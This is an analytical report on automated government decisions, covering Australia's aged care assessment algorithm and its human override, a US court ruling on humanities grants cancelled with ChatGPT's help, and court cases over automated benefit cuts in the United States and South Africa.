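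The department has relied heavily on the size of the national trial, which collected 22,002 assessments. But Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the department, was much more cautious. It mainly considered whether the data were suitable for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a period with no direct effect on funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

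Taylor Fry also noted that fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors seldom used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. The large sample of 22,002 does not by itself show that the resulting funding levels are right.

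The government's main argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of the old Home Care Packages at level four, the highest level, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

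The regional gap is much stronger evidence than the unspent money. Some regions may have had sicker applicants, and Pugh's figures don't adjust for that, but it would take a very large difference in health to explain a gap between 60 and 25 per cent, so older people in the strict regions had a real grievance. People also leave funding unspent when no local provider has the staff to help them, and the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, later cited limits on provider capacity as the primary cause of a A$1.4 billion underspend.

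### What an internal review could change

By the time of the hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests for internal review of assessment decisions since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181, and in 24 of those the person received a different decision.

That is about 13 per cent, but the tool was not necessarily right in the other 87 per cent. A reviewer could correct a wrong answer and obtain a new result. But the criteria in the Rules appear to bind reviewers as well as delegates. If so, a reviewer who agreed that the level was clinically too low would still have had to confirm it, provided the answers were accurate. People asking for review were also at a disadvantage because they often did not know what scoring had produced their level.

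A count of how often delegates disagreed with the tool's results would be better evidence of the tool's quality, but the department's officials could not tell the senators how many times delegates had challenged a result.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. Anderson's report, published on 26 October, concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent" (quoted in Orange City Life).

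That finding bears directly on the government's case, because the government removed the override to make decisions more consistent. Anderson also wrote that the department had failed to understand "key components of the legal framework" that it had set up itself, and might still not understand them. The last-minute instructions to assessors are consistent with that criticism.

Anderson found failings in the checks on the tool. The department had pointed to its trials and consultations, but these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he found that there had been no meaningful consultation on the current model. The department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts or verified that all assessors had the mandatory clinical qualifications. This particularly weakens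 its defence, because it had told assessors that their clinical judgement would shape the result through the answers they recorded. Anderson also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

Anderson found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt inquiry's two recommendations on automation. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he called the tool a "technological black box" without more openness. Thirteen days before launch, officials had discussed the recommendation to open algorithms to independent experts. One official wrote that they could scrutinise this algorithm because "it is not a black box model".

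The two views are compatible because experts can easily inspect a regression equation, but only once the department releases it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results.

His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people had received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that he described many outcomes as inappropriate, but that cannot be a measured error rate. The report is strong evidence of poor design, weak checking and assessors' lack of authority to override the tool. It does not show how often the tool underestimates needs.

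The article in the Hindustan Times says the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they then receive and see which amounts produce good outcomes. It found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support each person would need, and experts can disagree. The article also warns that the algorithm may systematically give people less support than experts would, although without outcome data this is only a suspicion. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

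Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was for Parliament to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, a comprehensive review of the legislation on needs assessment and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the recommendation on override without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

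### A bill, a referral route and two inquiries

Before the report came out, the Senate had voted to restore the override. The opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock backed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which would make three changes (HelloCare, 2026). Qualified assessors could vary a result if, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor used the tool and what part professional judgement played. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm's result was wrong would have a right to reassessment.

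The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. In August the bill was still before the House of Representatives, where a government is harder to outvote, according to GC News' *Human touch back in care*. In November a Senate committee was still asking for the same change in the law.

On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised his own mechanism, which would let delegates refer a case to the System Governor, the Secretary of the department, who would have discretion over the result (Caroline Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Rae expected this to help only a "small number of people" whose needs the tool did not capture neatly. The government had already let delegates return an assessment containing errors to the assessor.

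Anderson doubted that the referral route would be enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Until then, an older person whose answers are accurate but whose level is wrong has no general way to get it changed. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority. It intends to publish the findings and table them in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

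The Senate committee's interim report contained 19 recommendations on Support at Home, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The committee's senators argued that the algorithms frequently underassess need. Labor's members reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

### Discretion and its price

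Suppose Nora, 83, copes well on the day of her interview but has twice left a pan burning at night. If no scored question covers these incidents, the assessor can only type them into a free-text box, and the algorithm puts Nora at level 3. A delegate with an override could read the note and approve level 4. If the assessor ticked the wrong box, no override is needed, because the delegate can already send the assessment back.

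Overrides are a poor remedy when the formula undervalues a whole condition, because they depend on each delegate noticing the problem. Nora might get more help while someone with the same illness in the next town gets nothing extra. Changing the rule for everybody is fairer. The government did something like this in June 2026, when it announced a special priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease after complaints that the tool did not capture how urgent their cases were. But that took seven months, and people with a fast-moving disease may not have that long. An override would have protected some of them in the meantime, and the department could have learned where the formula was failing from a cluster of overrides for one diagnosis.

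How much overrides would reduce consistency depends heavily on the wording of the test for allowing them. "Not in the older person's best interests" is a broad test, since more funding is in almost anybody's interests. A generous delegate could use it to raise most results, and the old regional gaps might return. "Clinically inappropriate" is narrower. It also matters whether delegates can lower results as well as raise them. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes the Senate's bill as allowing an override where the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If delegates can only raise results, the tool's overestimates stay in place and total spending goes up.

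Rae said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add around five months to waiting times, claims that Egan calls unsubstantiated. Even the lower figure seems too high if assessors would override the tool only occasionally. The average step between neighbouring levels is about A$9,600 a year, so A$6 billion would be enough to raise more than 600,000 people by one level for a year, but only about 390,000 had ongoing packages in June. The estimate may cover several years or include the reassessments that the bill would allow. Delay is a more plausible concern, because some 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and a right to reassessment would add to the queue. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, which is enough to justify an investigation but does not show how common they are.

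The present arrangement is also less consistent than it looks. The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors can record different answers for the same person, particularly if one visits her at home and the other telephones. An assessor who is sure that Nora needs level 4, but can't override the algorithm, may be tempted to score her mobility a little lower. There is no public evidence of how often this happens, and it would be very hard to detect. An override with a written reason at least leaves a record that the department can compare across regions and contractors.

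Sending every exception to the Secretary's office would probably produce more uniform decisions than leaving them to hundreds of delegates, and it would make spending easier to control. It would also be slower and move the decision further from the person who met Nora. A reasonable compromise would be to let delegates override the tool on narrow clinical grounds, have a second clinician check large increases, and have the department publish override rates by region. The national trial may provide some of the evidence needed to estimate the cost, if the department recorded when assessors overrode the tool and in which direction.

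## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT in the United States

In early April 2025, letters went out cancelling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and public education. Each letter ended with the name of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that McDonald had not made the decision. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, had chosen the grants, partly by asking ChatGPT about them.

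In the Australian aged care system, the law requires the delegate to accept the algorithm's result. McDonald had the legal power to refuse the cancellations, and he objected to some of them, but the people who drew up the list overruled him.

### The chair and the Council

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave its grant-making power to a chairperson, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The chair must act with the advice of the National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chair and 26 private citizens with a record in the field. As McMahon explains in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the chair cannot approve or reject an application before receiving the Council's recommendation, unless the Council takes unreasonably long or the grant is for $30,000 or less and the Council has delegated the decision. The chair may disagree with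 the Council, but chairs have followed its advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

These rules cover the award of grants. The statute has far fewer provisions on what happens afterwards, and McMahon accepted that the chair need not consult the Council before every step against a grantee, so the missing advice did not decide the case. The important points were that the statute also gave the chair the powers over existing grants, and that those powers depended on how a particular recipient had performed. A general federal regulation does let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of cancellations, and those he could describe involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

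### A yes-or-no question

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include historically excluded groups. A February order gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with DOGE. NEH staff rated each award made under President Biden high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and related topics.

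DOGE sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh to the agency. Neither had worked in government or assessed a humanities project before. By the time they met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay". He called these words "Detection Codes" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

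Fox then went back to grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

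Asking whether something relates "at all" to an undefined idea encourages a yes. ChatGPT classified the project "How the City Became Plastic" as DEI. It was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT's stated reason was only that the industry had influenced city officials, followed by "#DEI". In Albany, New York, a foundation wanted to restore the city's oldest surviving house from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT classified this as DEI too, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. McMahon remarked that the Dutch settlers were "most assuredly not a historically marginalized group".

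Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings and sent the resulting lists to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

### The chair's objection

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". He added that he would prefer McDonald to stay on their side, but that McDonald should let them know if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

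McDonald tried to save some of the projects the next day. He wrote that where the stated rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, Fox had no justification for cancelling it and should let it continue. But he conceded in the same email, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They cancelled a grant for Holocaust education at Seton Hall University that McDonald considered neither DEI nor wasteful.

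DOGE staff drafted the notices, added the typed signature "/s/ Michael McDonald" and sent them from email addresses outside the agency's official system. McDonald had allowed them to use his name. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

One version of the notice told recipients that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked whether they had complied. The notice didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar could not have known from it that she needed to argue that her project had nothing to do with DEI.

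### Who decided

McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", and the government took the same position in court. This position is plausible on its face, since agency heads routinely sign decisions that other people have prepared and may lawfully adopt a recommendation without redoing the work. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still describes McDonald as the one who cancelled the grants, on information from "subordinates".

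McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf". When he disagreed with DOGE, he could recommend that it spare a grant, but he could not make it do so. McMahon also relied on messages from other NEH officials. The director of research programmes wrote that "this was not an agency decision", and the chief information officer told a grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award without NEH staff realising. When lawyers asked McDonald why particular grants had survived while similar ones had not, he did not know.

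Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest, because officials writing to disappointed scholars have a reason to blame somebody else, and any agency head might struggle to explain individual choices in a list of more than 1,400 grants. McDonald's email is much stronger evidence because he wrote it before anyone had sued, it went against the position he later took, and Cavanaugh confirmed under oath that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation.

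In McMahon's view, allowing DOGE to use his name was McDonald's "one and only decision", and it did not turn DOGE's choices into the agency's. One could argue that he made a decision by giving in, since he could have refused to lend his name and told grantees that the letters were invalid. But McMahon's view seems right, because the chair's job under the statute is to judge grants, and McDonald had judged that some of these should continue. Her choice to decide the point without a trial is more open to challenge, because the central witness had sworn the opposite. She thought the documents contradicted him so thoroughly that no reasonable person could accept his account.

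The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, with nothing on the selection criteria, DOGE's role or the use of ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. In July 2025, before any of this had come out, she had ruled that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. She ruled the other way once she had the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

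### Three grounds for the ruling

McMahon found that no Act of Congress gave DOGE authority over the grants and that the President's orders gave it only an advisory role. She held that the orders could not have given it more, because an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld. In a dispute about access to DOGE's records, the government had itself told the Supreme Court that the unit's authority was "purely advisory".

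She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but when it pays private people to express their own ideas, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their viewpoint. McMahon held that NEH grants fund private speech, noting that grantees can hold the copyright in their work and that the agency disclaims their opinions in its standard terms. The government had ended 1,057 grants because DOGE perceived a link with DEI. She held that it also violated the First Amendment by treating grants as suspect because the Biden administration had awarded them.

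The remaining ground was equal protection under the Fifth Amendment. The government needs an exceptionally strong justification to classify people by race or religion, and a strong one to classify them by sex. ChatGPT had answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It had answered no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans". When lawyers asked Fox why a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

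If McDonald had gone through the list himself and agreed with every line, that would have removed the objection about who had authority to decide, but the constitutional violations would have remained.

### What the court held about AI

McMahon held that once officials act on labels that an AI system has produced, the Constitution applies to those labels as if the officials had written them. Government lawyers had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. She compared that argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant.

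The ruling does not depend on McMahon's other remarks about AI. For example, she speculated that the repeated requests had steered ChatGPT towards the answers Fox seemed to want, which is plausible. She did not hold that an agency may never use a chatbot to sort grants. She decided the case on the Constitution and the humanities statute, not on the separate federal rules for high-impact AI.

The result would probably have been the same if Fox had used only a keyword list, because McMahon treated his "Detection Codes" as unlawful classifications in themselves and DOGE lacked authority whatever tool it used. A perfect classifier would have spared the house in Albany, but the list would still have been unconstitutional. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE had set out to eliminate grants because of the ideas it saw in them.

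ChatGPT made the case easier to prove than a keyword match would have, because it left a written reason for each grant. McMahon counted hundreds of grants for which the only reason given was a race, sex or other protected trait.

The ruling leaves open how carefully an official who does have authority must check a chatbot's work. The plaintiffs had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its actions. A 120-character answer to a question about an undefined term looks very weak by that standard. McMahon did not decide this claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and because winning it would have gained the plaintiffs nothing further.

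### The government's arguments and the appeal

The government's best argument on appeal is probably that the case belongs in a different court. The Tucker Act sends claims for money under a federal contract to the Court of Federal Claims, and the government said that a dispute over cancelled grants is a contract dispute. The Supreme Court sided with the government, at least in part, in two emergency orders in similar cases in 2025. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided one of them, thought the ordinary federal court probably could not hear the challenge to the grant terminations themselves. McMahon said her case was different because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's authority, and asked her to undo the cancellations without ordering payment. She added that the Court of Federal Claims cannot grant that kind of relief, so under the government's reading no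 court could hear constitutional claims like these.

WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that government lawyers defended the cuts as lawful steps to carry out the President's directives and reduce discretionary spending. They also argued that the government need not subsidise every kind of speech. Their defence has some merit, since elections are supposed to change what governments spend money on, and McMahon agreed that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants within the limits of the statute. But Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE treated those same subjects as grounds for cancellation.

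The government's answer on equal protection was weaker. It denied having classified grants by protected characteristics, which is hard to reconcile with Fox's testimony. It also said it was rewarding merit and cutting waste, but nobody had compared the merit of any projects.

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she also ordered it to rescind them and prohibited it from giving the money to anyone else. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the order does not require the government to pay grantees immediately. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026, and the case was ongoing in late August.

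For some grantees, the ruling came too late to restore what they had planned. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. She said the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. Her grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

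## Courts on automated benefit cuts in the United States and South Africa

Judges hearing cases about automated benefit cuts have mostly asked whether people knew why the agency had cut their benefits and could contest the decision in time. They have seldom asked who made the decision, though the ruling on the humanities grants depended partly on that. In the United States, this approach goes back to two Supreme Court rulings from the 1970s.

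### Two rulings and a lost health plan

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged a system that stopped their payments first and offered a full hearing later. The Supreme Court sided with them under the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking property without a fair procedure. It reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting. The city had to offer a hearing before it stopped the money. It also had to give notice with detailed reasons and let recipients appear in person, offer evidence, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official had to decide based only on the evidence from the hearing and state the reasons.

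*Goldberg* guarantees a human decision before a cut takes effect, but only to recipients who ask for a hearing. Its reasoning applies whether a caseworker or a computer proposed the cut.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a prior hearing for Social Security disability benefits. These do not depend on financial need, and the Court thought written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for deciding them. It set out three factors for working out how much procedure a person is due:

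- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Carlissa Caudill, a Tennessee woman with advanced lung disease, received SSI, a federal payment for disabled and older people with very little money. SSI automatically entitled her to TennCare, the state's version of Medicaid. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes design defects in TennCare's new eligibility software that affected people whose coverage depended on SSI. TennCare sent Caudill a questionnaire that did not ask about SSI, concluded that she fitted none of its eligibility groups and ended her coverage in September 2019. She avoided treatment for two months, until TennCare checked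 her SSI records after a letter from lawyers.

The balance clearly favours asking the Social Security Administration before ending her coverage. Her interest was about as strong as such interests get. The risk of error was high because the software had missed the decisive fact and the form gave her no reason to mention it. Asking would probably have caught the mistake, and the burden was evidently manageable, since TennCare introduced exactly that check in 2020.

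The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* does not clearly favour a human decision-maker. Under it, a human reviewer is one possible safeguard, and must prevent enough errors to justify the cost. A reviewer looking at the same incomplete record as the software might have prevented very few errors.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system, which the state introduced in October 2013, searched unemployment claims for mismatches between what claimants and their employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged wages, spreading an employer's quarterly figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant didn't reply or chose the wrong answer from a list, the system recorded fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits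 plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

A mismatch in wages may be evidence of an overpayment, but fraud also requires intent to mislead. A person's failure to answer a question they never saw is not evidence of that intent.

Brown, Richardson and colleagues, in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a 2020 report for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, put the number of accusations at roughly 48,000, five times as many as under the previous system. They report that a state review found 93 per cent of the fraud determinations wrong, but that figure came from an early batch of cases that the software had decided alone. By the end of the state's review in 2017, the error rate was 85 per cent for about 40,000 such cases and 44 per cent for about 22,600 in which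 staff had taken some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of staff involvement, but a process in which almost half of fraud determinations are wrong is a very poor safeguard.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the agency had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to be heard. The state mainly argued that they could not sue it for damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could, under the due process guarantee in the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. Michigan had stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, so the court did not need to decide whether a human must make them.

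### Arkansas and the rule nobody had properly announced

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care Medicaid would pay for. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and relies on his parents to help him eat, dress and change position. Brown and colleagues report that his paid care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. The money no longer covered his mother's work, and the family began to consider a nursing home.

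Some of the cuts came from coding mistakes. The software company had used a version of the algorithm that left out problems caused by diabetes. A separate error in the coding of cerebral palsy, Ledgerwood's condition, gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. These mistakes were discovered only after people had started suing.

The decisive ruling came in May 2018, when a state judge barred Arkansas from using the new method because the department had not given the public proper notice of it. State law requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The department tried to bring the method back by emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. In 2019 the state moved to a different assessment system.

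Here a court applied Citron's argument about programmers as rule-makers. One such ruling protects everybody, and no claimant has to prove that the algorithm miscounted her hours. But the protection can be temporary, because an agency may adopt the same algorithm again if it announces it properly. Public comment might have stopped the state from replacing nurses' judgement with fixed hours, but it would probably not have exposed a mistake in the vendor's code.

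Idaho used software to set individual care budgets, and more than 4,000 people with intellectual and developmental disabilities joined a class action after the state made cuts without explaining them. According to Brown and colleagues, a federal judge found that the state had built the tool on a small, unrepresentative set of data, and that copying so much information by hand made human error very likely. The state also failed to update the tool each year for current costs and had no process for auditing whether its budgets met people's needs. The court held these failings unconstitutional.

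### Tennessee's letters and appeals

TEDS, the software that cut off Caudill, decides eligibility for a programme that covers about 1.7 million people. The consultancy Deloitte built it, and TennCare launched it statewide in 2019. Unlike the old systems, it can approve an application overnight with no human involvement.

TEDS also had serious faults. For several months it did not consistently load the markers for people who still qualified because they had once received SSI. Until 2020, workers had to look for the missing markers in other data, and they did not always do so. TennCare put some people in the wrong household when it moved its records into TEDS. It could not tell who was affected, so it relied on them to appeal or reapply.

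The letters made these errors hard to find. Every termination letter stated that TennCare had looked at the person "for different kinds of coverage", which was often untrue. TennCare cited a 95-page set of rules as its legal basis in letters to more than 179,000 people. Kimberly Hagan, the official in charge of eligibility, admitted that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare still kept the general citation for over three years after it finished rewriting the rules, because it considered other system changes more urgent.

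When someone appealed, TennCare's lawyers first checked whether the appeal raised a "valid factual dispute", meaning one that would entitle the person to coverage if she was right. If they saw none, they asked for more information and could then close the appeal without a hearing. They closed Caudill's first appeal this way because she had not pointed out that TennCare had overlooked her SSI.

TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals between March 2019 and October 2022. It resolved about 84 per cent in the person's favour without a hearing and held 6,706 hearings. Another 5,767 people had not withdrawn their appeals but got neither a hearing nor a favourable result. The 84 per cent does not measure the software's error rate, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal and some may have won by sending in missing documents. The federal government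 had also suspended most Medicaid terminations during the pandemic. Still, many people evidently had to appeal to keep coverage they were entitled to.

In August 2024, after a five-day trial, the judge ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Due Process Clause and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He found that it had not considered all the categories in which people might qualify, had sent misleading letters and had unlawfully denied hearings. According to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*, he called TennCare's response to the system's problems largely "lethargic". The plaintiffs lost on several other points.

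The ruling established liability but ordered no changes. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee confirmed in its September *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) that the decision was neither final nor open to appeal. According to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs, the court then sent the parties to mediation and will hold a hearing on remedies if that fails. The plaintiffs asked for individual notices, a real chance to appeal, and coverage to resume until TennCare had properly reassessed each person. They did not ask for damages or for a human to make each initial decision.

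### South Africa's automated means test

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with almost no income. It began in May 2020 as pandemic relief, and about eight million people now receive it. Under regulations from 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, then ran two automated checks. The first was a search of government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. The second was a query to the applicant's bank about how much money had come in that month. SASSA refused applicants whose total was above the income limit, now R624.

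Suppose Sipho's sister sends him R700 to buy school shoes for her son. The bank check counts it as his income, and SASSA refuses the grant. He can appeal to an independent tribunal, but the regulations bar any evidence that he did not give SASSA when he applied. He cannot submit his sister's message explaining the payment, so the tribunal has little to consider beyond the same bank total.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. Judge Leonard Twala ruled in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and Twala thought it absurd to expect applicants to correct the state's records. SASSA itself had called the bank check a blunt instrument. Twala held that the "fully automated" process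 was unfair and unreasonable and violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

Twala defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, Sipho's R700 is neither. Twala also struck down the online-only rule, the two automated checks and the ban on new evidence, and declared the income limit and the size of the grant invalid. Government lawyers had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, so that part of his ruling is probably the least likely to be overturned.

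The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is uncertain. A 2021 research report, which predates the 2022 regulations, estimated that the system falsely rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, which Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes to the updated digital process. But the 2022 regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall does not measure the effect of the checks alone.

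Twala chose a very broad remedy, declaring the provision for bank checks invalid altogether. The applicants had offered a narrower alternative, under which SASSA would ignore the bank results until it satisfied the court that it had corrected the faults. The Treasury had argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and that bank records are the most reliable evidence of income. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, and the narrower order would have given the state a reason to build a better safeguard.

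The government appealed and defended the regulations before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the judges questioned whether an online-only system unfairly shut out people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The government warned that the High Court's orders could cost up to R139 billion a year. Correcting the automated checks cannot account for most of that. The highest estimate of newly eligible people in allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* is 13 million. At R370 a month each, they would add about R58 billion to a budget of roughly R36 billion, so the R139 billion seems to include the cost of a higher grant as well.

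The court had still not given judgment in late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has meanwhile announced a new data platform that will check grant recipients against more public records.

### Why judges left the first decision to software

None of these courts ordered the state to have a human make the first decision. The Tennessee judge found fault with the letters and the denial of hearings, and the Arkansas judge required proper rule-making. Twala's order let people apply to officials at SASSA's offices and bring new evidence and explanations to a tribunal on appeal.

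Twala was wary of giving officials more freedom. He criticised the regulations for leaving officials with "unfettered discretion" because they did not explain how to resolve a conflict between the bank and database results. Mark Gaffley, the legal scholar interviewed by Wits University, also thinks automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring.

The claimants' lawyers have generally wanted safeguards on automated systems rather than a return to manual decisions. The National Health Law Program, which helped bring the Tennessee case, argues that automated systems will rarely if ever be perfect. It campaigns for safety nets that let a person learn that an agency used such a system, identify the error and correct it. That is a sensible priority for programmes where most decisions follow set rules. Tennessee's staff also made serious mistakes. In August 2023 a worker wrongly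 ended the coverage of Curtis Amos, a paralysed man who needs eleven hours of nursing a day, without sending any notice.

Fraud is different because someone has to judge what the claimant intended. This makes the case for having a human decide first much stronger, provided the official investigates and does not simply confirm the flag. American agencies have sometimes chosen to require a human decision, as Medicare did for refusals in its trial of AI screening.

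The courts' approach leaves the gap that Robodebt exposed, however, because a hearing helps only the person who asks for one.

### What a late remedy cannot restore

DiJuana Davis and her five children lost TennCare coverage in August 2019 because the agency had merged her records with another family's and sent her letters to the wrong address. A call-centre worker wrongly told her that all she could do was reapply. TennCare restored the family's coverage in October and backdated it. By then Davis had missed an operation that TennCare had approved, and when she tried to reschedule it she was pregnant and could not have it. The judge found that she suffered significant complications in the pregnancy that the operation would have prevented.

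Backdating works tolerably well for a bill that can be paid later, but it doesn't make up for missed treatment or a month without food. In South Africa, the money may also never be recovered. Someone whom SASSA wrongly refused every month from February 2025 to November 2026 has missed R8,140, and Twala's order did not provide back pay for such people. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) notes that the appeal has also kept his orders from bringing immediate changes.

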